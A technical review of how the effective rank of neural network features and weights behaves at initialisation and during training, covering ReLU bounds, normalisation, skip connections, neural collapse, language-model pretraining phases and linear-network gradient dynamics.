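Real pre-activations are not independent, but Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) prove in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* that the bound holds without that assumption. For one hidden ReLU layer with normally distributed inputs, the stable rank of the activations is, with high probability, at most slightly more than $\pi$, whatever the weights are. For a deeper layer, the bound holds for any inputs and any earlier weights, provided that the layer's own weights are random and normally distributed. This covers every hidden layer of an untrained ReLU network.

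The result extends to transformers, the architecture of current language models, at random initialisation. Inside each feed-forward block, the activations just after ReLU have a stable rank of at most $2\pi$. Elsewhere in a transformer block, the bound grows with the square of the layer number, so it is weak for deep layers. Neither bound depends on the width of the model or the length of the text. The proof assumes ReLU activations and that each token's vector is rescaled to a fixed length before each part of the block.

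Text also has a low stable rank before any weights act on it. If each token is represented by a vector of zeros with a single 1 at the token's index in the vocabulary, the stable rank of the resulting matrix equals one divided by the frequency of the most common token. Davis and Drusvyatskiy measured a stable rank of about 26 in a run of NanoGPT, a small language model, so the most common token made up nearly 4% of the text.

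They also confirm that centring removes the effect. When the weights are random and the layer's width grows in proportion to its number of inputs, the variances that remain after subtracting the mean all stay within constant factors of one another, so the centred stable rank grows in proportion to the width.

The strength of the effect depends on the activation function. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, measured untrained layers of width 256 and got an uncentred stable rank of 3.09 for ReLU, close to the predicted 3.14. GELU and SiLU, which are smooth and have smaller averages than ReLU, gave 5.16 and 7.86. Tanh, which is symmetric around zero, gave 50.66. Gated units such as SwiGLU, which multiply the results of two separate weight matrices, also avoid the dominant direction. Davis and Drusvyatskiy found that the average activation of these units is small at initialisation and that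 the stable rank grows with the width. The bound of $\pi$ therefore doesn't apply to language models with gated blocks.

The dominant direction can affect training as well as measurement. *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (2026) derives its size for a family of networks that store and retrieve patterns. With $K$ hidden units, $B$ inputs and mean activation $m$, the mean adds a squared singular value of about $KBm^2$, while the others are of order $K$. If $K$ and $B$ grow in proportion, this largest value grows as $K^2$, and a learning rate that suits the other directions eventually makes training unstable.

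In a deep ReLU network without normalisation, the shared part builds up from layer to layer. If two inputs have feature vectors with cosine similarity $c$ at one layer, then at the next layer, with wide layers and random weights, the similarity is

$$c' = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2} + (\pi - \arccos c)\,c\Big)$$

Two perpendicular inputs have cosine similarity $c = 0$. After one layer their similarity is 0.32, the same $1/\pi$ as before, and over the next three layers it rises to 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68. After eight layers it is 0.83, an angle of about 33 degrees. Huh and colleagues computed rank from cosine similarities without centring, so the shared mean must cause part of the fall in rank with depth in their ReLU networks. Their linear networks have no such mean, so the fall there comes from the matrix products alone.

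### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values before the activation function so that they have a standard size over a batch of inputs, and usually also subtracts their average. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues compared ReLU networks with and without it on small images of clothing, using a width of 128 and depths from 1 to 32. At initialisation, the rank of the last hidden layer collapsed with depth in the plain networks but stayed high in the normalised ones. When trained for 75 epochs, plain networks of more than about 10 layers learned essentially nothing, while the normalised ones lost only a little training accuracy even at 32 layers.

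They prove part of this for linear networks. With batch normalisation, the feature rank, averaged over the layers, is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$ for a network of width $d$, however deep it is. They measure rank by the participation ratio without centring, which they show is a lower bound on a thresholded rank. The proof needs inputs of full rank, random weights distributed symmetrically around zero, and small steps from layer to layer. In simulations with a million layers, the rank grew as $\sqrt{d}$ even without small steps.

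Batch normalisation doesn't merely slow the loss of rank. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, sent two perpendicular inputs through a plain random network and found that their features became more and more aligned. When they sent two very similar inputs through a network with batch normalisation, the features became nearly perpendicular. They measure this with an orthogonality gap $V$, which is zero when the features of all $n$ inputs are perpendicular and equally long. Writing out its definition gives a direct link to the uncentred participation ratio:

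$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{1}{n} + V^2$$

A gap of zero therefore means that the participation ratio is $n$, its maximum for $n$ inputs. Their theorem bounds the average gap after $\ell$ layers by

$$2\Big(1-\tfrac{2}{3}\alpha\Big)^{\ell} + \frac{3n}{\alpha\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a lower limit on the smallest singular value of the features at every layer. The first term vanishes with depth. The second does not, and it is small only if $n$ is well below $\sqrt{d}$. The theorem is therefore informative only for small batches in wide networks. Like the earlier one, it is for linear networks, though Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach conjecture that a similar one holds for nonlinear ones.

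The earlier paper also tested whether feature rank matters for training. A pre-training step that raised the rank allowed very deep plain networks to learn, and some did better than networks with batch normalisation. An initialisation chosen to lower the rank of normalised networks made them hard to train.

### Skip connections and the placement of normalisation

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the loss of rank but don't always prevent it. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues prove that a linear network with skip connections and normally distributed weights still approaches rank 1 as its depth goes to infinity, unless the layers' own contributions shrink as the network gets deeper. Real networks are often too shallow for this to show. In the residual network studied in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, the feature rank before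 training was only 5% higher at the start of the network than at the end.

In Gowda and Mittal's study of small networks, 27% of 4,084 training runs ended in the early, lasting collapse described in the previous section. This collapse was more common in deeper networks and rarer in those with skip connections.

ReLU's mean can cause problems even with skip connections, because every layer adds its own mean to the features they carry forward. Everett shows that the sum of these means grows faster with depth when no second weight matrix follows the activation function. In that case, every layer's mean has a large component in the direction where all units are equally active. The means of any two layers have a cosine similarity of $1/\pi$ (Everett measured 0.320), so the sum grows in proportion to depth. A second random matrix, like the one in a transformer's feed-forward block, turns each layer's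 mean in a different direction, so the sum grows only as the square root of depth.

In untrained networks of 512 layers and width 256, the strongest direction held nearly all the energy with one matrix per layer, 70% with two, and 8% with tanh. With two matrices, the stable rank was therefore about 1.4, but the remaining energy was spread over so many directions that the entropy rank on singular values was still about half the width.

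Normalisation stops the collapse in rank only if it subtracts the mean after the activation function. Everett found that rescaling the features alone made no difference. Subtracting the mean before the activation function slowed the collapse but didn't stop it, because each ReLU makes the mean nonzero again.

The effective rank of a network's Jacobian depends on where normalisation sits relative to the skip connection. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each component of the input changes slightly. It describes the network at one input, whereas a feature matrix covers many. In the "pre-norm" arrangement, normalisation acts only on what goes into each layer. The features carried by the skip connections grow roughly as the square root of the depth, so later layers change them by a smaller and smaller proportion, and the effective rank of the Jacobian levels off at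 a moderate value. In "post-norm", normalisation rescales the sum of the skip connection and the layer's output, so every layer changes the features by the same proportion, and the rank of the Jacobian falls towards zero as a share of the width.

Everett trained both types on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the Jacobian's rank at initialisation was only 1–2% of the width, accuracy dropped towards 10%, the level of guessing. A low feature rank was much less harmful. Networks with one matrix per layer and pre-norm rescaling started with a feature rank of around two at large depths, yet their accuracy was within a percentage point of that of the two-matrix networks at every depth up to 1,000. CIFAR-10 is an easy task, and a low feature rank might do more harm on a harder one.

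Such a one-matrix network starts with a feature rank of about two, so an optimiser that kept the rank near its initial value would keep it low. An optimiser can preserve a high rank this way only if the network started with one.

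## Does training lower the rank?

Training usually lowers the feature rank of image classifiers, often to roughly the number of classes. Other networks keep a high rank, keep a low rank throughout, or gain rank as they learn. The claim that gradient descent leaves the feature rank near its initial value is therefore true of some networks but not in general. Only a few studies measure the same network both at step 0 and at the end of training.

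### Before and after in the same network

In *Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Nam, Mingard and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes. The last hidden layer had 1,024 units. They trained the network in two ways from the same random initialisation. In one run they froze the hidden layers and fitted only the output layer, which left the features untrained. In the other they trained every layer with SGD for 200 epochs. The effective rank of the features was 118.8 in the first run and 11.2 in the second. Both networks classified every training image correctly, so fitting the data did not require this tenfold fall in rank.

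Nam and colleagues use an adjusted entropy rank on squared singular values. They leave out the strongest direction, which is usually the same for every input in a trained network, compute the entropy rank of the rest and add 1. This has roughly the same effect as centring the features, so the fall in rank isn't an artefact of the shared mean that ReLU produces.

A network with a narrower last hidden layer has to change its features to fit the training data. When the hidden layers stayed frozen, a five-layer convolutional network needed about 1,000 units in its last hidden layer to fit MNIST perfectly, but 20 were enough when all layers could learn. For CIFAR-10, Nam and colleagues estimate that frozen features would need about 50,000 units, one for each training image. A standard network has a few hundred, so one that fits CIFAR-10 perfectly must have changed its features a good deal. This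 doesn't show whether the rank rises or falls.

When a network's rank starts low, training can't lower it much. In a small network that learned a step function of a single number, the effective rank (this time with every direction included) fell from 1.6 to 1.2.

*Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* gives before-and-after values for every layer. The network has six blocks with skip connections and 64 units per layer, and it learned to guess hidden tokens in synthetic sequences. The sequences come from a Markov chain, a random process in which each token depends only on the one before it. For a chain with a short memory, the entropy ranks on singular values were:

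| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| After 10,000 steps | 14.4 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The network has no attention, the mechanism through which tokens exchange information, so the features at each position depend only on the token there. With a vocabulary of 16 tokens, the feature matrix has at most 16 different rows, so its rank cannot exceed 16. The untrained network started at this maximum, and its last layer lost almost 90% of its rank during training.

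Much of the fall in rank happened late. The rank of layer 3 had halved to about 8 by step 8,000, then reached 3.4 by step 10,000, a total fall of more than fourfold. Stopping the run at step 8,000 would therefore have understated the fall.

With a longer-memory chain, the rank stayed at about 8 to 11 in every layer. The paper interprets the contrast as selective compression, in which the network discards information that doesn't help prediction and keeps the rest. The experiment doesn't support this very well. The loss counts only the hidden tokens, the network receives a vector of zeros in place of each one, and no information passes between positions. The table reports the features of the visible tokens, which therefore never affect the loss. Their rank can only have fallen as a side effect of updates driven by the loss on the hidden tokens. Since the rank is uncentred, a large shift common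 to all tokens would be enough to produce such a fall. The result is still good evidence that gradient training can destroy most of a feature matrix's rank, even when doing so doesn't reduce the loss.

In the same experiment, averaging the features over each sequence makes the rank for the long-memory chain appear to fall 6.5-fold between the first and last layers, but the rank at individual positions doesn't fall. A long-memory sequence stays among a few tokens for about 30 steps, so the averages of different sequences form a few clusters whatever the network does.

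### Neural collapse and the number of classes

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of compression that they named neural collapse. It appears in classifiers with K equally common classes, typically when training continues long after the network has fitted every example. The features of all training examples in a class converge to a single point, and the K points end up at equal distances from one another.

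Subtracting the average of the K points leaves K vectors that add to zero, so any one is determined by the others and together they span at most K−1 dimensions. Because the points are equally spaced, the variance is the same in each of those dimensions. Every measure of effective rank therefore gives exactly K−1 for centred features, which is 9 for ten classes and 99 for a hundred. Without centring, the average of the points can add one more dimension.

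Nam and colleagues found that the rank can approach the number of classes much earlier. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network with skip connections, on CIFAR-10, and its effective rank was already close to ten after five epochs. The test accuracy went on improving until epoch 200, when the rank was 10.5. (Their adjusted measure gives K, not K−1, for fully collapsed features, because they add 1 for the direction they left out.)

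By contrast, a four-layer fully connected network with 512 units per layer had a feature rank of 129.9 on the same images at epoch 200, when its training and test accuracy had both levelled off. Training therefore didn't lower the rank to the number of classes, but we can't tell from this measurement alone whether it lowered the rank at all. On MNIST, the feature rank of the same kind of network reached the number of classes within a few epochs, so the outcome depends on the combination of architecture and data. It also depends on the amount of data. ResNet18 compressed its features to ten directions when trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, but not when trained on 1,000.

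Nam and colleagues found that a network's features can shrink to one direction per class even on random data, where there is nothing to discover, so this shrinkage alone doesn't show that a network has discovered what the classes have in common. They suggest that the compression comes from the dynamics of training.

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar fall in fully connected networks on MNIST and in ResNets on CIFAR-10. The feature rank dropped sharply after a short initial phase, and it dropped faster and further in wider fully connected networks and deeper ResNets. In the largest fully connected network, it shrank to as little as 1/300 of its earlier value. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because the paper multiplies the feature Gram matrix by a factor based on the sizes of the weight matrices before computing the rank. Such a factor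 changes a rank only if the rank counts directions above an absolute cut-off, as this one does, so part of the 300-fold fall may reflect changes in the size of the weights.

### Does the rank move towards the task rank?

The task rank is the number of directions the output needs. In a classifier, the number of classes limits it, while in regression the researcher can set it directly. Huh and colleagues drew many random nonlinear networks of depth 1 to 16, trained each with gradient descent until it fitted its training examples perfectly, and compared the distribution of feature rank before and after. Training moved the distribution towards the task rank, but depth limited how far it could move, and deeper networks ended with lower rank. The networks of depth 4 and 8 did best on new examples.

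If training moves the rank towards the task rank, the rank will fall in a shallow network that starts above the task rank and rise in a deep network that starts below it.

A deep network also starts with a low feature rank, so its low final rank might be left over from initialisation. To check this, Huh and colleagues trained linear networks with 32 by 32 weight matrices, at depths up to 32, to reproduce a map of rank 24. They ran gradient descent for 4,000 epochs, chose the best learning rate for each depth and reported the median of five runs. With the default initialisation, deeper networks started and finished with a lower rank. They then started every network from the same low-rank distribution as the 32-layer one. The shallow networks still finished with a higher rank than the deep ones.

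The networks all began with the same distribution of feature ranks but ended with different ones, so they can't all have stayed near their starting ranks. This is evidence against the claim that gradient descent leaves the feature rank unchanged.

Huh and colleagues conclude that deep networks tend to learn low-rank features and are "insensitive to initialization". Their experiment supports the slightly narrower claim that depth affects the final rank even when the initial rank is the same. It doesn't show that a network of a given depth finishes with the same rank from both starting points, and they also describe initialisation as "not insignificant". The deepest networks failed to fit the training data despite an extensive search over training settings, so some of their low rank may be due to incomplete learning.

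The plotted ranks run from 1.0 to 2.5. They are entropies without the exponential, so they correspond to about 3 to 12 directions, which is still below 24. Part of this gap comes from the measure, since only a map with 24 equal singular values would have an entropy rank of 24.

Gowda and Mittal tested whether task rank affects feature rank in a similar setting and found that it did not. Across 2,268 networks, they compared the task rank with the lowest feature rank they observed in each network. The rank correlation was 0.008 for stable rank and 0.004 for entropy rank, and the average lowest stable rank stayed between 2.7 and 2.9 for every task rank from 1 to 64.

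The two results conflict less than they seem to. Huh and colleagues measured the last hidden layer of networks that had learned the task. Gowda and Mittal recorded the worst bottleneck anywhere in the network, even when the network had learned nothing. In more than half of their runs, this bottleneck had a stable rank of almost exactly 1, so the rank in those runs was the same whatever the task.

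### Four kinds of trajectory

Gowda and Mittal also tracked feature rank during the training of 4,084 small networks. Each network learned a linear map with 64 inputs and 64 outputs from 32 examples, and they varied the depth, activation function, optimiser, initialisation and skip connections. They sorted the runs into four types by which layer had the lowest rank. In this table, a run succeeds if its training loss ends below 0.001.

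| Type | Criterion | Share of runs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent high rank | Stable rank above 1.5 at every recorded epoch | 42.8% | 35% |
| Collapse and recovery | Stable rank falls to 1.5 or less, then ends above 1.5 and more than 0.1 above its lowest value | 4.6% | 83% |
| Persistent low rank | Stable rank falls to 1.5 or less without such a recovery, but the final entropy rank is above 1.5 | 25.6% | 41% |
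| Destructive collapse | Stable rank ends at 1.05 or less and the final entropy rank is 1.5 or less | 27.1% | 1% |

The "persistent high rank" type in the first row, which covers about 43% of networks, is defined by a stable-rank threshold of 1.5, with no comparison to the initial rank. At that threshold, the strongest direction holds two-thirds of the energy. A network whose stable rank fell from 20 to 1.6 would qualify, as would one whose stable rank rose from 2 to 20, so the row doesn't show that 43% of networks keep their initial rank.

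Plain ReLU networks also start close to the threshold. After four random ReLU layers, the features of two unrelated inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.68. With 32 inputs, this gives an uncentred stable rank of about 1.45, which is below the threshold, so many of these networks would fall in one of the three lower rows before any training.

The synthetic runs have no record at step 0, but each epoch is a single gradient step on all 32 examples, so the first record is nearly a measurement of the untrained network. In a larger set of 6,804 runs with three random seeds, all 2,846 networks with destructive collapse had a stable rank of 1.05 or less at that first record. The collapse was almost certainly there from the start. Gowda and Mittal describe these networks as trapped in an early state and do not attribute the collapse to training.

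Half of the 6,804 runs started with every weight matrix at rank 1, which makes collapse look more common than it would normally be. Destructive collapse occurred in 54% of the runs that started this way, compared with 29% under the default initialisation. The 29% figure is the better guide to ordinary training, although it still comes from networks that have no normalisation and are often very deep.

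Using only 32 examples also limits the results, because it caps the feature rank and makes a map of rank 64 indistinguishable from one of rank 32. Nam and colleagues found that ResNet18's features depend on the number of training images even at 1,000 or 5,000, so trajectories on 32 examples may not carry over to networks trained on millions.

Only a few runs recovered, but they show that training can raise the feature rank. They were also the most successful at fitting the training data, though this doesn't measure generalisation. Gowda and Mittal find the same link using only early information. Of the networks that had collapsed and begun to recover a quarter of the way through training, 36% went on to fit the data, compared with 5% of those that were still stuck. This comparison doesn't adjust for depth, optimiser or initialisation, so recovery may be partly a sign that a run had good settings.

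### The same types on real images

Gowda and Mittal repeated the analysis on 306 CIFAR-10 models, including convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. Of 192 plain convolutional networks, 41 met the criterion for destructive collapse, and all 41 classified images no better than guessing. No network with skip connections collapsed this way, but two of the eight deepest vision transformers without them did. The criterion matches failure partly because Gowda and Mittal chose its entropy-rank cut-off using the same 192 networks.

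Another 18 of the plain convolutional networks kept a high rank throughout, and all of them failed too. They had 32 layers and sine activations, and were trained with SGD. Their gradients had vanished to exactly zero in every layer. These networks fit the claim that the feature rank stays near its initial value, but only because they never learned.

One successful network shows how much the answer depends on the measure and the layer. It was a plain convolutional network that reached 90% accuracy:

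| Epoch | Accuracy | Lowest stable rank in any layer | Average stable rank | Lowest entropy rank in any layer | Average entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 1.19 | 2.2 | 13.5 | 166 |
| 10 | 47.6% | 1.21 | 1.9 | 14.2 | 88 |
| 50 | 83.5% | 1.13 | 2.7 | 19.8 | 53 |
| 300 | 90.4% | 1.05 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 33 |

Averaged over the layers, the entropy rank fell fivefold while the stable rank rose by about a third. The lowest entropy rank rose until epoch 50 and then fell below its starting value. Each column alone would support a different conclusion about whether training compressed the features, enriched them, or enriched and then compressed them. By the criteria above, the network belongs to the "persistent low rank" type.

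With batches of 128 images, epoch 1 comes after about 390 gradient steps, so it is a poor substitute for step 0 here. The network was still at chance accuracy, but its features could have changed by then.

Papers also differ in what they call a high or low rank. Gowda and Mittal say that their six ResNets retained a high rank, with final entropy ranks between 11.6 and 14.5. These values are close to the number of classes, ten, which Nam and colleagues treat as the mark of strong compression.

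### Language models compress, expand and compress again

A language model has tens of thousands of output classes, one for each token, so the number of classes does not tightly limit the rank of its features. Li and colleagues measured the feature rank at many points in the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of open models with published intermediate versions. They used 15,000 texts and models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

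The feature rank collapsed quickly at the beginning, while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. It then grew two- to threefold over a much longer period before shrinking again. Li and colleagues found this sequence in both families, at all sizes and in the intermediate layers. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model also showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so the loss curve doesn't show these changes.

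The phases coincided with different kinds of learning. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions grew more like those of a simple lookup table of short phrases from the training text, and were most similar near the end of this phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the later contraction. Li and colleagues describe these links as correlations, and the amount of text the models had trained on also grew throughout.

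Two properties of a simple model explain the phases. The model has a linear map from inputs to features and a linear classifier on top, and it is trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. It learns frequent classes before rare ones, and it tends to store new information along directions that are already strong. The features of the frequent classes separate first. The features then spread out as the model becomes more confident about these classes, which raises the rank. When the rare classes separate, there are not enough dimensions for each to have its own, so the model reuses the strong directions and the rank falls.

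The toy model showed all the phases only if some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. If either condition was missing, the rank rose and levelled off. Both conditions hold in language models, where a few words make up much of any text and the vocabulary is far larger than the layer width. The analysis shows that these conditions can produce the phases, but it leaves out attention and nonlinear functions, so they may not be the cause in OLMo-2.

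These measurements show that gradient training changes the rank of language models a great deal, but they don't establish whether a finished model has a lower rank than an untrained one. The two- to threefold expansion starts from the low point after the early collapse, so the final rank could be above or below the initial one. If the two were close, a before-and-after comparison would miss both the collapse and the expansion.

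Language models do not always compress their features to a few directions either. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), the lowest feature rank in any layer of a 20-layer model was 173 out of 512. The study's models had skip connections and normalisation, and none came close to the rank collapse that occurs in transformers without them.

### What happens to the weights

Weight rank starts high, so it can fall a long way, and one strong new direction can sharply lower some measures of it. Suppose training adds to a random 512 by 512 matrix one direction three times as strong as the strongest already there. The stable rank falls from 128 to about 15, while the entropy rank on singular values falls only from about 412 to 408. Reports of falling weight rank therefore depend even more on the measure than reports of falling feature rank do.

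*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports the most consistent decline in rank. Yunis tracked the singular values of every weight matrix in four kinds of network: a convolutional image classifier (VGG-16), an image generator (a UNet), a speech recogniser (an LSTM, which processes a sequence one step at a time) and a transformer language model. He mostly used hyperparameters from existing work, so the networks reflect normal practice. The large singular values grew faster than the small ones, and the weight rank generally declined in almost every matrix, by different amounts in different layers.

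His measure is the entropy of the normalised singular values, divided by the exact rank of the matrix. It leaves out the exponential, which makes changes look smaller than they are. For a random 512 by 512 matrix the entropy is about 6.0, so halving the number of effective directions lowers the measure by only about 12%.

Yunis also tested whether networks depend mainly on the strong directions of their weights. At each stage of training, he removed the weaker half of the singular values from every weight matrix except the last, and the networks performed almost as well. Removing the stronger half hurt performance much more. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing the strongest directions from the features of language models had little effect on accuracy. The two experiments used different models and methods, but they are a good reason not to assume that a result about the important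 directions of the weights also holds for the features.

In *Dynamic Rank Adjustment for Accurate and Efficient Neural Network Training*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. They expected the same decline, but only three layers lost rank noticeably. The others stayed quite stable throughout training.

The disagreement may come from the measure. Shin and colleagues divide the largest singular value by the smallest and treat a rising ratio as a loss of rank. This ratio ignores the singular values in between. A matrix with fifty singular values of 10 and fifty of 1 has a ratio of 10 and a participation ratio of 51. If 49 of the large values shrink to 1, the ratio is still 10 but the participation ratio is 3.9. A single singular value close to zero can also make the ratio enormous while the effective rank barely changes. Their result therefore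 shows that the weakest directions of most layers did not die out relative to the strongest, but not that the effective rank of those layers stayed the same. The networks also differ, since ResNet20 has skip connections and VGG-16 has none.

Even in a single network, the weight rank doesn't always move in one direction. When Huh and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, the weight rank fell at first and then rose. The same happened when they replaced each layer with a product of several matrices, which adds depth without changing what the network can compute. They call this unexpected and suggest that earlier theory didn't predict it because that theory assumes special initialisations and infinitely small training steps.

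In transformers, the direction in which rank changes depends on the matrix's role. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* tracked the stable rank of every weight matrix. For the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others, it settled within the first quarter of training, at a level that depended on the optimiser. For the matrices that write each layer's result into the skip path, it kept growing for as long as training remained stable. An average over all the matrices would hide this difference.

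*Logic Before Language* (2026) found that the stable rank of attention weights dropped sharply early in language pretraining, then plateaued. Models first trained on formal logical derivations generally started language training with a lower weight rank than randomly initialised models, so the rank at the start of a training stage can depend on earlier training. During the logic stage, the weight rank fell continually with no clear plateau, whereas training on other kinds of symbolic data lowered it only in the first steps.

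Labels also affect the weight rank. Yunis trained three kinds of network on true labels and on random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising them. The middle layers ended with a higher weight rank when the labels were random. He also studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts to generalise. The weight rank dropped across the network at the same time as the validation loss, both in a small transformer that learned modular addition and in a 12-layer network on MNIST. This happened only with enough weight decay. Yunis notes that Fan and colleagues earlier found a drop in feature rank at the same point in deep networks, so in this case the two ranks seem to fall together.

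Training doesn't always lower the rank. *GRRR* (2026) examined how language models' weights change during post-training, the shorter stages that follow pretraining, such as supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Across 42 comparisons of a model before and after such a stage, the singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed, although the weights moved a lot and the models behaved differently. Post-training mostly shifted the strength of the matrices from some directions to others without making it more or less concentrated.

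The feature rank does change during these stages. Li and colleagues tracked it through three of them in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model. It rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, rose again when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and fell steadily during reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers. The two studies used different sets of models, but together they suggest that a language model's feature rank can rise or fall while its weight rank barely changes.

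## Why does rank fall in some networks and stay put in others?

Under plain gradient descent, the rank falls when a few directions grow much faster than the rest. It stays about the same when the random starting weights are so large that the network can fit its data by adjusting them only slightly. Both outcomes follow from the same equations, which researchers can solve exactly for some linear networks but which describe ReLU networks and transformers only partly.

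### How fast a singular value grows

Take a linear network with two layers and look at one principal direction of the product $W_2W_1$. Call the strength of the first layer along that direction $a$ and the strength of the second $b$, so the product has the singular value $\sigma = ab$. A change in $a$ reaches the output only after multiplication by $b$, and the reverse holds for $b$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, this gives

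$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,g, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,g, \qquad \frac{d\sigma}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)\,g$$

where $g$, the gradient strength, is how steeply the loss falls as $\sigma$ grows. If the two layers are equally strong, $a^2+b^2 = 2\sigma$ and the growth rate is $2\sigma g$. The singular value then grows in proportion to its current size, like money at compound interest.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, prove the general formula for a linear network of $N$ layers:

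$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,g_r$$

Here $g_r$ is the component of the negative loss gradient along the $r$-th direction. The proof assumes that neighbouring layers start balanced, meaning that $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^\top$, which is approximately true when the weights start near zero. With one layer the exponent is 0, so a singular value's size has no effect on its growth. With two layers the exponent is 1, and it approaches 2 as layers are added.

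Suppose two directions start at 0.001, with gradient strengths fixed at 1 and 0.5. In a two-layer network they grow as $0.001\,e^{2t}$ and $0.001\,e^{t}$. The first reaches 1 when $e^{2t} = 1000$, and $e^t$ is then 31.6, so the second has reached only about 0.03. At the same point, the second would be at 0.50 in a one-layer network and 0.006 in a three-layer network. As long as the gradient strengths stayed fixed, the weak direction in the three-layer network could not pass 0.008, however strong the other one became.

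The features' strengths are a little more even across directions than the product's. In a balanced two-layer network, each layer has strength $\sqrt{\sigma}$ along a direction where the product has strength $\sigma$, so the first layer's strengths in the example are 1 and 0.18.

Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on matrix completion, where the network sees some entries of a matrix and fills in the rest. The matrices were 100 by 100, with rank 5 or 10. With few visible entries, networks of depth 3 and 4 recovered the hidden ones far better than networks of depth 2, and their solutions had lower effective rank. The results also counted against an earlier conjecture that gradient descent minimises the sum of the singular values, because when entries were scarce, the networks reached a lower effective rank but a larger sum.

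### Why the rank can climb back

Gradient strengths don't stay fixed in real training, because the gradient along a direction shrinks as the network learns it. For squared error and inputs that vary equally in all directions, $g = s - \sigma$, where $s$ is the strength the task requires. If the required strengths are 1 and 0.5 and both directions again start at 0.001, a two-layer network follows this course:

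| Time | First singular value | Second singular value | Participation ratio of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.007 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.749 | 0.049 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.224 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.498 | 1.47 |

The rank falls almost to 1 and then rises to 1.47, the participation ratio of the map that the network had to learn. If the data determine every direction, then, fast growth of the strong direction lowers the rank only temporarily. The rank stays low only if training stops early or the data leave some directions undetermined, as the missing entries do in matrix completion.

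Starting from a smaller value lengthens the stages. From 0.001, the first direction is halfway to its target at time 3.5 and the second at 6.2. From 0.000001, the times are 6.9 and 13.1. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) summarise earlier work showing that training in linear networks spends a long time near a series of saddles, points where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. The first saddle is at zero weights. The next is the best rank-1 fit, then the best rank-2 fit, and so on. Training ends at the first of these fits that matches the data.

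### Why the start has to be small

A weak direction has less time to fall behind a strong one when both start close to their final size. In a two-layer network with fixed gradient strengths of 1 and 0.5, the weak direction has grown to the square root of its starting value when the strong one reaches 1. Starting values of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5 put the weak direction at 0.03, 0.32 and 0.71, with participation ratios of 1.00, 1.20 and 1.80.

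Large starting weights can also leave the first layer almost unchanged by training, as an example with a single direction shows. The equations for $a$ and $b$ imply that $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant under gradient flow. Suppose the target for $ab$ is 1, the first layer starts at $a = 2$, and the second starts at $b = 0$. Then $a^2 - b^2$ stays at 4, and training ends with $a = 2.06$ and $b = 0.49$. The first layer changes by only 3%, and nearly all the learning happens in the second, which is called lazy training. If $a$ starts at 0.02 instead, it grows fiftyfold to 1.00, which is called rich training.

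Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, solve the same problem for a whole layer. Their first layer starts with $d$ equal singular values of $\sqrt{2\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ sets the initialisation scale, and their second layer starts at zero. If the task has $k$ outputs and the final input-output map has singular values $s_1,\dots,s_k$, the first layer ends with

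$$\sigma_i = \Big(\sqrt{s_i^2+\gamma^2}+\gamma\Big)^{1/2} \text{ for } i \le k, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{2\gamma} \text{ for } i > k$$

The values below are for 100 input dimensions, one output and $s_1 = 1$. The first layer's participation ratio starts at 100 in every row.

| Every singular value at the start | Strongest at the end | The other 99 at the end | Final participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
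| 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 1.04 |
| 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 8.4 |
| 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 99.96 |

The weight rank falls in the first row because one singular value outgrows the other 99, which end exactly where they started. If the inputs are 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length, the feature matrix has the same singular values as the first layer up to a common factor, so the feature rank falls or stays the same along with the weight rank.

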